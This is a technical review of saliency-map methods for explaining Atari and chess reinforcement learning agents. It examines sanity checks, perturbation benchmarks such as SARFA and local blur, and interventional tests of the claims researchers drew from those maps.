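An inverted map leaves the objects dark and highlights their surroundings. Under the formula, this can happen whenever the filters that respond to objects have negative weights. Inversion also explains most of the instability of the two products, since a zero in one map makes the product zero at that point, whatever the other map shows.

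Guided Backpropagation only faintly marked the paddle in Breakout, where Grad-CAM did better. But Grad-CAM missed Seaquest's oxygen bar and the divers already on board. Any good player needs the bar to know when the submarine has to surface. Grad-CAM may have missed these features because it averages each filter's gradient over the whole screen, which dilutes an effect confined to one small strip.

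Neither version of Grad-CAM helped explain particular actions. Rosynski and colleagues had expected the map for an action to highlight the fish that the agent was fleeing or aiming at, but it did not.

Rosynski and colleagues present their results as a challenge to Greydanus and colleagues, arguing that the gradient's lack of physical meaning is not always a problem. But Greydanus and colleagues were objecting to the unconstrained gradient, which Rosynski and colleagues also found too noisy to be of much use. Their study included no perturbation maps, so it can't show whether Guided Backpropagation does as well as blurring.

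### Bugs that the score did not reveal

The best argument for the repaired maps is that they helped find mistakes in code. An early version of the two-stream agent with attention scored more than 3,000 points in Seaquest, about as many as a similar agent without the mistakes. Guided Backpropagation showed that the network was learning only in its advantage stream, while the gradients from the value stream were strong but chaotic. Rosynski and colleagues traced this to two of their own programming errors in the value stream: a wrongly connected layer and a mistake where the two streams merged.

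In a second case, an A3C agent with bidirectional recurrent layers, which read a sequence forwards and backwards, failed to learn, and its map was blank. Maps computed from each layer showed that only the first three layers were learning, and the agent improved once LSTMs replaced the bidirectional layers. The printed gradients at the output were also zero, so the map was not essential here.

The maps also exposed the narrow strategy of two Seaquest agents, which had learned to stay within one band of depth and shoot left and right. Their maps strongly marked the fish inside the band and hardly marked those outside it, which suggests that the agents would cope badly if the fish behaved differently. However, the raw gradient map for the A3C agent's critic also showed the band "very clearly".

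These are useful discoveries, but a map can expose a broken network without being faithful to a working one.

### Replacing the learned weights

The main objection to Guided Backpropagation comes from the parameter-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. In its cascading form, the test has four steps:

1. Make a saliency map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random values, and make a new map of the same image.
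3. Measure how similar the new map is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.

For Inception v3, this took 17 stages. Another form of the test randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest trained. Once the top layer is random, the network's outputs are meaningless, so a map that explained the original outputs should change.

The raw gradient and Grad-CAM passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every tested method that leaves the gradient unmodified during the backward pass was sensitive to randomisation.

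With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, but the correlation between the pixel rankings, with signs included, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The method multiplies gradients by the image's difference from a baseline, so the bird's shape stays visible even when the gradients are noise, and a viewer could easily have missed the change.

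Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test. Adebayo and colleagues overstated the problem when they reported that both methods' maps stayed the same at every stage. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. They repeated the test without the bug and found that Guided Backpropagation maps still did not depend on the later layers. This is enough to fail the test because the last layer determines which answer the network gives.

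### Partial recovery of the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why the maps look good but depend so little on the later layers. A rectifier is active only if its filter has a positive dot product with the image patch it covers, so every active filter resembles its patch at least slightly. The raw gradient adds up the active filters with both positive and negative signs, and in a random network the resemblances cancel out. Guided Backpropagation adds them with positive signs only, so with enough random filters the differences between them average out, leaving the patch itself.

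The effect appears in the two-pixel example, where the image is (2, 1) and the active filters are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The guided map, (1, 1), has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the image, where 1 means the same direction. The true gradient, (0, 2), has a similarity of 0.45.

Nie and colleagues proved that, for a random network with one convolutional layer, the guided map approaches the input image as the number of filters grows, whichever output it is meant to explain. Under the same conditions, the raw gradient map approaches random noise. With 256 random filters, Guided Backpropagation produced a recognisable picture of a cat. Small filters matter here because a small patch takes fewer filters to recover. A network without convolutions, even with 70,000 hidden units, could not match the picture that a convolutional network produced with 64 filters.

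In a trained network the recovery is only partial, because the learned filters respond to edges and other patterns and block patches that lack them. This removes the background and leaves the object. Nie and colleagues kept the trained weights of VGG-16, a photograph classifier, up to its last group of convolutional layers and randomised the weights above. The guided map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the classifier labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the raw gradient map greatly but barely affected the guided map.

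Sixt and colleagues found a related failure in common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. Those versions multiply one matrix per layer, each with no negative entries. Each multiplication narrows the range of directions the result can take, until the top layer can change only the strength of the map, not its pattern. Their proof does not cover Guided Backpropagation, for which they rely on Nie and colleagues.

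In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, arguing that a guided map shows which information from the image the network used rather than how much each pixel mattered. In their experiments, setting most of the weights in the upper layers to zero removed much of the maps' content, so the maps are sensitive to at least some changes in those layers. But they also found that maps from random networks resembled the input more closely than maps from trained ones, so a clear outline of an object is not evidence that the network has learned.

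### What the rebuttal rests on

Rosynski and colleagues conclude that the objection does not seem to apply to reinforcement learning agents. They base this on how the maps looked and on the bugs they found, but they never randomised a network.

Some of what Rosynski and colleagues saw counts against the comparison with an edge detector. An edge detector would have outlined every fish in Seaquest, whatever its depth. Convolutional filters respond identically to the same shape anywhere on the screen, so if the fish looked alike, the difference in their brightness on the maps must have come from later layers. Guided maps of the value and advantage streams also differed, although the two streams share their early layers. But Rosynski and colleagues described some of these differences as slight and reported no measurements of them.

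Results from photograph classifiers may also not carry over to Atari agents. Nie and colleagues estimate that recovering patches of 27 values to within 10 per cent takes at most about a thousand filters, and that larger patches need more. The first layer of a typical Atari network has only 32 filters, each covering 256 values, so recovery may be much less accurate.

The outcome of a sanity check can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation maps marked the right object and looked different from maps of a random network, so the method passed. A Seaquest screen, with its many objects, is arguably closer to those images than to a photograph of one bird. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still uses Guided Backpropagation as its example of a method that fails sanity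 checks.

Other observations by Rosynski and colleagues fit the recovery account better than their own explanation. They saved a copy of the two-stream agent with attention after 325 episodes, when three-quarters of its actions had been random. G1Grad-CAM gave its most readable maps of that agent then, and showed nothing once the agent was well trained. Rosynski and colleagues took the early maps as a sign that the network was starting to recognise objects well before the score began to rise at around 1,500 episodes. They recommended the method as an early check on training.

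But an untrained network might have produced similar maps. The Grad-CAM methods were usually applied to the first convolutional layer, where each filter's output is little more than a filtered copy of the frame. Adding up these copies can outline the fish whether or not the network has learned anything. Grad-CAM's success in the randomisation test does not rule this out, because Adebayo and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer.

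The rebuttal therefore does not answer the test, though its conclusion could be right for some agents. Maps of the same Seaquest frames before and after randomising the value stream would have addressed the objection directly. Huber and colleagues later ran the randomisation test on Atari agents, but they applied it to perturbation maps.

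## Five perturbation methods measured on four Atari games

The local blur method scores a spot by taking half the sum of the squared changes in all of the agent's logits, whichever action the agent chose. If blurring a spot raises six logits by 1 each, the spot scores ½ × 6 × 1² = 3, even though the policy stays the same. If blurring the ball lowers the chosen action's logit by 0.5 and raises the other five by 0.1, the agent becomes less likely to choose that action, but the ball scores only ½ × (0.25 + 0.05) = 0.15.

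Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) criticised the method for this in *Explain Your Move*, using a chess position as an example. Stockfish, a chess program, moves a white bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse, so it gets a high score. Removing one of Black's pawns makes a different bishop move more attractive, so the pawn also gets a high score, although the value of the chosen move stays the same.

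In a Q-network, a change shared by all the outputs means the situation has become better or worse, but it doesn't help explain the choice of action.

### How SARFA scores a change

Puri and colleagues proposed a different score, SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. Let s be the original state, s′ the altered one and â the action that the agent chose. SARFA first applies a softmax to the Q-values and measures how far the share of the chosen action falls:

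P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

This is the specificity term. Adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves it at zero.

The relevance term concerns the other actions. SARFA applies a second softmax that leaves out â, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, between the results for s′ and s. It then sets K = 1/(1 + D_KL). K equals 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing, and approaches 0 as they are reshuffled. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is small if either of them is small:

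S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose the chosen action starts with a value of 2 and the other five start with 0. Blurring the ball, as above, lowers the chosen action's share from 60 to 45 per cent. The other five stay equal to one another, so K is 1 and the ball scores 0.26. The spot that raises all six values by 1 scores 0.

The relevance term seems weaker than Puri and colleagues intended. Suppose blurring a third spot leaves the chosen action at 2 but raises one rival from 0 to 2. This resembles the case of the black pawn, which SARFA is meant to suppress. Δp is 0.20 and K is 0.68, so the spot scores 0.31, more than the ball. Removing the relevance term by setting K to 1 would raise the score only to 0.34.

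The softmax also makes the score depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward in a game would double the Q-values of a perfectly trained agent and leave its decisions unchanged, but it would change Δp.

### Chess puzzles and three Atari games

Puri and colleagues gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty skilled players, either without a map or with a map scored by SARFA, by the rule of Greydanus and colleagues, or by the drop in the chosen move's Q-value.

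| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 s |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 s |
| Rule of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71 s |
| Drop in the chosen move's Q-value | 24.6% | 102 s |

Every map was made by removing one piece at a time, so the study compares scoring rules without any blurring. Players who saw maps that added together the changes to all moves did worse than players with no map, which supports the criticism. Puri and colleagues observed that those maps often confused people by marking pieces unrelated to the tactic. However, players did worst with the third rule, which uses only the chosen move's change. The paper's text describes this rule as marginally better than no map, but its own figures contradict that. Removing the white queen lowers the Q-values of all moves, including the chosen one, so scoring only the chosen move doesn't distinguish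 pieces that matter to that move from pieces that matter to the position in general.

In a second test, three experts marked the important pieces in each of 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps agreed with them best, with a 0.92 chance that a marked piece outscored an unmarked one. That figure did not change when Puri and colleagues removed an irrelevant piece from every board. Combining SARFA's two terms by the harmonic mean also worked better than using either alone.

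Both tests measure how useful the maps are to chess players. A map that highlights the winning tactic helps a player find it, whether or not the map shows how Stockfish chose the move.

Puri and colleagues compared the Atari maps only by eye, with no measurements. They used the trained A3C agents and sample frames that Greydanus had published, and blurred the frames in the same way. SARFA marked fewer regions in Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders. Puri and colleagues considered the omitted regions irrelevant to the action, but had no independent way to check. They acknowledged that SARFA shares some weaknesses with earlier methods: it can't show that an empty square matters, it treats each feature separately, and it may create positions that the game doesn't allow.

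### The benchmark

Huber and colleagues compared SARFA and the local blur method with occlusion, RISE and LIME. They trained one Q-network on each of four games. The networks played Breakout and Space Invaders very well, and Ms Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. Each network received the last four frames and had no LSTM, so it retained no information from earlier inputs. For these agents, the blur score is half the sum of the squared changes in all the Q-values.

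The benchmark includes only methods that need just an agent's inputs and outputs, for people who can't inspect the network. This excludes gradient maps, so the benchmark can't show whether blurring improves on them.

Perturbation methods depend on settings such as patch size, which researchers often adjust until the maps look reasonable. Huber and colleagues instead tested 4,918 combinations of settings on ten frames chosen to represent 1,000 frames of Ms Pac-Man. Among the combinations that took at most three seconds per map, they kept the one that scored best on their main test. For the local blur method, this gave a radius of 3 pixels, with a combined score of 0.94. A radius of 5, which matches the spacing that Greydanus and colleagues used, scored −0.84. Smaller radii did better still, but a radius of 1 took 23 seconds per map.

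Tuning the methods on the same measure used to compare them may favour those with more settings to try. The local blur method had only ten settings, while RISE had hundreds.

### Random weights in the output layer

Huber and colleagues ran the parameter-randomisation test on 1,000 frames from each game, beginning with the output layer. They believed that nobody had tested different perturbation methods this way on any kind of network before. Most of the maps changed about as much as those of the best gradient methods in earlier studies. LIME's maps kept their edges, probably because LIME divides a frame into the same patches whatever the network's weights.

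The local blur method was the main exception, since its maps depended little on the output layer's weights. This is a serious fault, because that layer determines the final value of each action. Greydanus and colleagues found that their maps changed during training, which is compatible with this result because training alters every layer.

To find the cause, Huber and colleagues made two variants. One replaced the blur with black discs, and its maps still depended little on the output layer. The other kept the blur but used occlusion's scoring rule, the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, and its maps depended much more on the output layer. They concluded that the original score reflects a general disturbance of the outputs because it counts every action, and they presented the result as the first computational evidence for Puri and colleagues' criticism.

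Some algebra suggests why this happens. Let Δh be the change in the last hidden layer when a spot is blurred, and W the weights of the output layer. The Q-values then change by WΔh. If the n actions have independent random weights with mean 0 and variance σ², the average score is

½nσ²‖Δh‖².

A spot that strongly disturbs the hidden layer tends to score highly with almost any weights, including trained ones. But the change in a single Q-value can be positive or negative, so new weights can turn a bright spot on the map dark.

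The successful variant therefore counted one action instead of all of them and kept the sign of the change instead of squaring it. Testing a variant that squared the change in the chosen action's Q-value would have shown how much each difference contributed. The successful variant also uses the scoring rule that did worst on the chess puzzles, so passing this test doesn't mean a rule is good at explaining a choice.

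### The insertion test

Passing the randomisation test can't show that a map ranks the pixels correctly. For that, Huber and colleagues used an insertion test, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) traces to a 2018 paper by Petsiuk and colleagues, the creators of RISE. The test has four steps:

1. Replace the whole frame with a blank.
2. Reveal the 84 pixels that the map ranks highest, about 1.2 per cent of the frame, and record the network's output.
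3. Reveal the next 84 pixels and record the output again, continuing until the whole frame is visible.
4. Plot the outputs and measure the area under the curve. A good map should reveal the important pixels early, so the curve should rise quickly.

Suppose a frame has four regions, and the ball contributes 3 to the output, the paddle 1 and the other two regions nothing. Revealing the ball first and the paddle second gives outputs of 0, 3, 4, 4 and 4, which average 75 per cent of the final value. Revealing the paddle third and the ball last gives 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4, which average 25 per cent.

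Huber and colleagues ran the insertion test, which reveals hidden pixels, from two kinds of blank image. One was black, the usual background colour in these games, so revealing pixels resembles adding objects to an empty screen. The other gave each hidden pixel a random brightness. They left out the opposite test, deletion, because it hides important pixels in much the same way as perturbation methods do.

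They also recorded two different outputs. The Q-value of the chosen action mostly reflects how good the situation is. To focus on the choice, they subtracted the average of all the Q-values:

A(I, a) = q(I, a) − (1/|𝒜|) Σ_b q(I, b),

where I is the input, 𝒜 is the set of actions and b runs over it. They call this an estimate of the advantage. The usual definition, Q(s, a) − V(s), would be of no use here, because an agent that always takes the best action has a state value equal to its highest Q-value, and the chosen action's advantage is then always zero.

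Q-values in Ms Pac-Man ranged from about 1 in some frames to about 50 in others, so Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value curve by the Q-value of the complete frame. They had also tried forcing every curve to run from 0 to 1, but this made the scores vary far more. They suspected this was because the agents sometimes gave the blank frame a higher Q-value than the complete one, which inverted the curve.

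### Scores on Ms Pac-Man

These are the average scores over 1,000 frames, including additional runs in which Huber and colleagues changed the perturbation used by occlusion and SARFA:

| Method | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, random | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
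| SARFA, black discs | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred discs | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME, SLIC segmentation | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.36 |
| Random maps | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

No method did well in every column. Occlusion was best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage, but only with a perturbation that suited the blank. With black patches, occlusion scored 3.08 for a black blank and 0.54 for a random one, which is worse than a random map. With grey patches, it scored higher for the random blank than for the black one, possibly because random brightness averages out to mid-grey over a small area.

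Occlusion's score of 3.08 is also strange. Every Q-value curve ends at 1, so an average above 1 means that partly revealed frames often had a higher Q-value than the complete frame. Dividing by small Q-values probably exaggerates this. The excess counts as success in this test, although a half-black frame is unlike anything the agent saw in training.

The difference between the Q-value and the advantage is also visible in the maps. In Ms Pac-Man, most methods often highlighted the score display, which matters for the state's value but not for the next move. Huber and colleagues found no SARFA map that highlighted it.

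### How the local blur method did

With the random blank, the local blur method scored 0.75 for the Q-value on Ms Pac-Man, below random maps, which scored 0.85. Across the four games, it beat random maps in all eight tests with a black blank but in three with a random blank.

Even the eight wins are weak evidence of faithfulness. Blurring barely changes a plain background, so blur-based maps rank objects above empty space for any network. When the blank frame is black, revealing objects first will usually restore the frame's content faster than revealing random pixels. An edge detector would also rank objects first, and would have been a more demanding baseline than random pixels.

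SARFA's score of 1.70 for the advantage with a black blank is more than ten times the local blur method's 0.15. Most of that difference comes from the black discs used in the benchmark's main run of SARFA, whose score fell to 0.23 when Huber and colleagues used blurred discs instead.

Comparing the blurred version of SARFA with the local blur method is a better test of the scoring rules, although the discs were probably slightly different sizes. For the advantage, SARFA did better in all four games with both blanks. With a random blank, for example, it scored 1.12 against −0.03 on Ms Pac-Man and 0.73 against 0.38 on Frostbite. For the Q-value with a black blank, the local blur method did slightly better in three games and tied in the fourth. Puri and colleagues' criticism predicts this pattern, because counting all actions mainly harms a map of the choice and does little to a map of how good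 the situation is.

### How far to trust the scores

Breakout was the exception to most of the pattern, and LIME did best there on most measures. On Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat every method in the main run when measured by the advantage with a random blank.

Scores also varied widely between frames. On Ms Pac-Man, the local blur method scored 0.75 (standard deviation 0.7) and the random maps scored 0.85 (standard deviation 1.5). If the 1,000 frames were independent, the gap of 0.10 would be about twice its standard error. But they came from continuous play, in which neighbouring frames are similar, so the evidence for a difference is weaker. The benchmark also used only one agent per game, so it can't show whether a second agent trained the same way would give the same ranking.

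Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, had already found similar instability with a classifier of small photographs. They removed pixels in the order given by four saliency methods and an edge detector, replacing them with either the average colour or random colours. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, the choice of replacement changed which method ranked first. Rankings also differed greatly from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means chance, the highest agreement was 0.48, below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as the minimum for reliability.

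Tomsett and colleagues also removed the least relevant pixels first. This produces the same images as an insertion test, in reverse order, because the most relevant pixels are the last to remain visible. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best in this version. Tomsett and colleagues explain that both give low relevance to large areas of uniform colour, which lose little information when painted over. They removed at most 100 of the 1,024 pixels, which corresponds only to the end of an insertion curve. But Atari screens have more uniform colour than photographs, so the same bias could easily affect the benchmark.

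Huber and colleagues used two blanks because of this work. They advise researchers to decide whether they want to explain the choice of action or the value of the state, and which changes to the frame are meaningful, before choosing a method. This is sensible advice, but if a method scores well only when the test alters frames as the method does, the score may reflect how the agent responds to black patches more than what it uses in ordinary play.

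### Attempts to make the tests consistent

Researchers have since tried to make these tests less sensitive to their settings, mostly with image classifiers. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared saliency methods under 40 set-ups, which varied the filling for hidden regions, the number of regions and the classifier. Removing the most relevant regions first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least relevant first, the order that matches insertion, produced 23. The rankings varied enough that someone could promote a particular method by picking a set-up in which it won.

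They trace much of the disagreement to the score of a random map. Suppose revealing regions in random order already gives an average probability of 0.8 for the correct class. A perfect map could then raise the insertion score by at most 0.2 but lower the deletion score by up to 0.8. If the random score is 0.2, these limits are reversed. The filling therefore determines how well each test can distinguish good maps from bad ones.

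Their solution is to subtract the deletion area from the insertion area:

SRG = insertion area − deletion area.

After the subtraction, a random map scores zero on average with any filling, and the highest possible score is always 1. This reduced the number of different rankings from 23 and 17 to 7, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the ranking. The same subtraction could help with Atari agents, where the agent's response to the blank evidently inflates some scores and makes others negative.

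Blücher and colleagues then used the measure to compare both families of methods on photographs, each divided into 25 regions. Hiding one region at a time and filling it from its surroundings scored 0.33, compared with 0.25 for raw gradients averaged over each region. Shapley values, which take combinations of regions into account, reached 0.47. This suggests that perturbation has an advantage even after averaging removes the gradient map's fine scatter.

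But the perturbation method used the same filling as the test. When the two fillings differed, the score for Shapley values fell by up to 0.07, almost as much as the 0.08 gap between hiding single regions and using the gradient. Shapley values still scored higher than all the other methods, so the filling mattered much less on photographs than on Ms Pac-Man.

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, by Duan, Li and colleagues, standardises the comparison with Meta-Rank, an open platform that runs eight methods on six types of network and four sets of images. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, but checks how other perturbations would change the scores. For medical images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists further choices that affect the result, such as the size of the altered regions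 and whether the test follows the predicted class or the true one.

Even consistent results would not show that the tests measure faithfulness. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines how the filling affects insertion and deletion, and calls both tests unreliable in their current state. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a deliberately wrong map, Fake-CAM, that can outscore leading methods on existing measures. The review attributes this to the altered images, which may differ from anything in the network's training data.

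## Moving bricks and altering scores to test what the maps suggest

Insertion and randomisation tests check properties of the map itself, but researchers who study agents usually want the map to support a claim about the agent, such as that it aims at tunnels or avoids nearby enemies. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen searched 90 papers for claims of this kind. For each of the 46 they found, they recorded whether it explained the agent's behaviour and whether anyone had tested the explanation by experiment.

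| | Gradient maps | Perturbation maps | Object maps | Attention maps | All maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 21 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 46 |
| With an explanation | 19 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| Tested | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Annasamy and Sycara ran two of the three tests. Their maps suggested that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside its usual path, and the agent passed it by. They also turned a triangular formation in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear it. Eight of the 11 perturbation claims come from Greydanus and colleagues, who tested none of them, since their hint-pixel experiment tested the maps rather than claims about ordinary play.

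Some claims are too vague to test. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that their Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show this to be false. A narrower version could be tested by replacing the diver with an enemy and checking whether the agent acts differently.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues propose that every claim state which concepts are salient, what representation this implies the agent has learned, and what behaviour that representation produces. The researcher then changes the game in a way that should leave the representation intact and checks whether the saliency stays on the same concepts.

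The experiments used *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018), a set of Atari games rewritten for testing agents. A researcher can pause a game, edit the stored positions of its objects and resume play. The game draws the new frame itself, so the edit leaves no half-erased objects.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

- A distortion alters the pixels but not the state of the game. Blurring a spot is a distortion, and so is the faint noise in an adversarial example.
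- A semantics-preserving intervention alters the state but keeps the concept under study. Mirroring the wall in Breakout moves the tunnel, but it is still a tunnel.
- A fat-hand intervention alters the state and, without the researcher intending it, the concept as well. Their example is teleporting the agent to a new position.

The same edit can belong to either of the last two kinds, depending on the claim being tested. Shifting the bricks preserves the tunnel but moves it from above the paddle.

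### Maps of whole objects

Atrey and colleagues made three maps of the altered states: a raw gradient map, a local blur map and an object map. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, introduced object maps because they thought pixel maps did not make clear which objects mattered. Their method slides a small picture of each type of object across the frame and notes where the two match. It then paints over one object at a time in the background colour and computes

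w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a),

where s is the frame, s_o is the frame without the object, and a is the chosen action. A positive w means that the object raises the expected return, and a negative w means that it lowers it.

This method also perturbs the image, about as locally as blurring does, but it removes one complete object, whereas a blurred spot may cover half the paddle and part of the ball. On a plain background, the result may even be a frame that the game could produce. But a researcher has to supply the small pictures, so the map can mark only objects that the researcher thought to look for.

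Object maps helped people less than their easy-to-read appearance suggests. Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people whether sets of maps belonged to clips of Ms Pac-Man that they had just watched. The participants were right 61.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People predicted the agent's next move correctly 58.0 per cent of the time with object maps and 56.5 per cent with plain screenshots, not a significant difference. The maps did help with some clips. In one, three-quarters of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, while 60 per cent of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards the pellets.

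### A tunnel in another place

The first hypothesis, which Greydanus and colleagues had made popular, concerned Breakout. It held that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and moves the paddle to send the ball there. If so, the saliency should move with the tunnel.

Atrey and colleagues trained an agent with A2C, an actor-critic method closely related to A3C, and shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways. Saliency on the tunnel faded when they shifted the bricks left and grew when they shifted them right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency still did not follow the tunnel. Local blur maps gave the same result when they mirrored the bricks alone and when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together.

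They conclude that the saliency depended heavily on location. The evidence appears to come from variations on a single frame, with no statistics, but the network's architecture makes the result unsurprising. The convolutional filters respond to a tunnel in the wall the same way wherever it is, but the next layer has a separate weight for every position in the grid. Only training can make the network treat a tunnel on the left like one on the right.

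Atrey and colleagues also say that the method would not work well for repeated changes to agents with memory. This matters for the claim because the agents of Greydanus and colleagues had memory in the form of an LSTM.

### A false score

The other two hypotheses concerned Amidar, a game like Ms Pac-Man in which the player has to travel along every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent might have learned to use the score to decide where to go next.

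Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 time steps of play, averaging over 50 runs. The agent's reward differed from normal under all four changes, mostly because it died early, and they single out the two disorderly changes, resetting the score and randomising it, as degrading play. Yet the saliency of the digits stayed close to its usual course. At each step, they computed how far the reward and the saliency had moved from those of the unaltered game, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* reports these correlations between the two differences:

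| Change to the displayed score | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | 0.149 |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Even the largest correlation, 0.286, accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation. The paper's text describes all but one of the object-map correlations as insignificant, while its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The p-values are what 1,000 independent observations would give, but successive steps of a game are far from independent, so neither statement is very reliable. When an agent died early, Atrey and colleagues carried its last reward forward and set its saliency to zero, which could create a correlation or hide one.

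The maps did better in this case than the paper's title suggests. They highlighted the score, and changing the score harmed the agent's play, so the agent probably does depend on the digits. But the maps could not show how it uses them. Suppose an agent turns left when the last digit is even and right when it is odd. Blurring the digits might disturb its output equally in both cases, giving identical maps for opposite moves. A map can therefore be faithful even if saliency stays the same while behaviour changes. Atrey and colleagues similarly say that saliency underdetermines behaviour.

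The drop in reward does not confirm that the agent uses the score to guide its actions. A score that counts down from 3,000 never occurs in a real game of Amidar, so the unfamiliar digits alone may have disrupted the agent's play. Editing the state ensures that the frame is drawn properly, but the frame may still be unlike any the agent saw in training.

### Enemies near and far

Enemies close to the player seemed to be more salient than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and fitted a line to each enemy's saliency against its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or further away and fitted the lines again. The hypothesis predicts negative slopes. These are the slopes, with p-values in brackets:

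| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001 (0.26) | −0.001 (0.97) | −0.052 (<0.001) | −0.374 (0.01) |
| 2 | −0.001 (0.35) | 0.013 (0.68) | −0.043 (<0.001) | 0.536 (0.16) |
| 3 | 0.004 (<0.001) | −0.008 (0.79) | −0.065 (<0.001) | −0.039 (0.92) |
| 4 | −0.008 (<0.001) | −0.011 (0.75) | −0.103 (<0.001) | −0.005 (0.98) |
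| 5 | 0.001 (0.13) | −0.033 (0.47) | −0.062 (<0.001) | −0.083 (0.71) |

The hypothesis fails for object maps. The slopes in ordinary play are tiny and differ in sign, and moving the enemies had no detectable effect.

The results for the blur maps are less clear. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for them either, but all five slopes in ordinary play are negative, with weak correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, so the impression that nearby enemies are brighter has some basis. This may be because blurring a spot over an enemy beside the player also blurs the player, which is almost always salient. But the same overlap should occur when enemies are moved, and in that case only enemy 1 shows a clear negative slope. With five enemies, at least one p-value as low as 0.01 would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time.

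The experiment could also have missed a weak effect. For enemy 2, the reported correlation of 0.132 and p-value of 0.16 imply only about 115 observations. Enemy 1 was salient more often, so it had a larger sample.

For gradient maps, the slopes in ordinary play were slightly negative. Atrey and colleagues report a slope and a correlation of exactly 0 for all five enemies after they moved. They take this to mean that distance has no effect, but five exact zeros seem more likely to mean that the saliency never varied, in which case the test could not have found an effect.

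The way the enemies move is a further complication. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) concludes from watching Amidar that its enemies follow fixed loops, probably stored as a list of positions. If a researcher moves an enemy, it jumps to the next position on the list in the following frame. An agent trained against such enemies could learn when each passage is safe without judging distances.

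Changing small regions or removing whole objects, one at a time, supported neither interpretation of the Amidar maps. For the score, the raw gradient maps tracked changes in reward slightly more closely than the blur maps did, but no map tracked them well.

### When the reading is wrong and the map is right

In the Breakout test, Atrey and colleagues assume that a policy should respond similarly to situations with the same meaning, so its saliency should be similar too. But an agent may treat left and right tunnels differently, and a faithful map of that agent would be asymmetric.

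Foley and colleagues had already found agents like this. They trained two with PPO, one for 10 million steps and one for 50 million. For every brick, they removed the rest of its column, leaving a tunnel that needed one more hit, and measured how long the agent took to finish it. An agent that aims at tunnels should finish any of these tunnels quickly. But the first agent tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen and the second to the centre column, regardless of the wall's layout. Foley and colleagues describe them as "only good at making one specific tunnel". Tosch and colleagues ran the same test and also found that one central column took little time, while most other bricks took about equally long.

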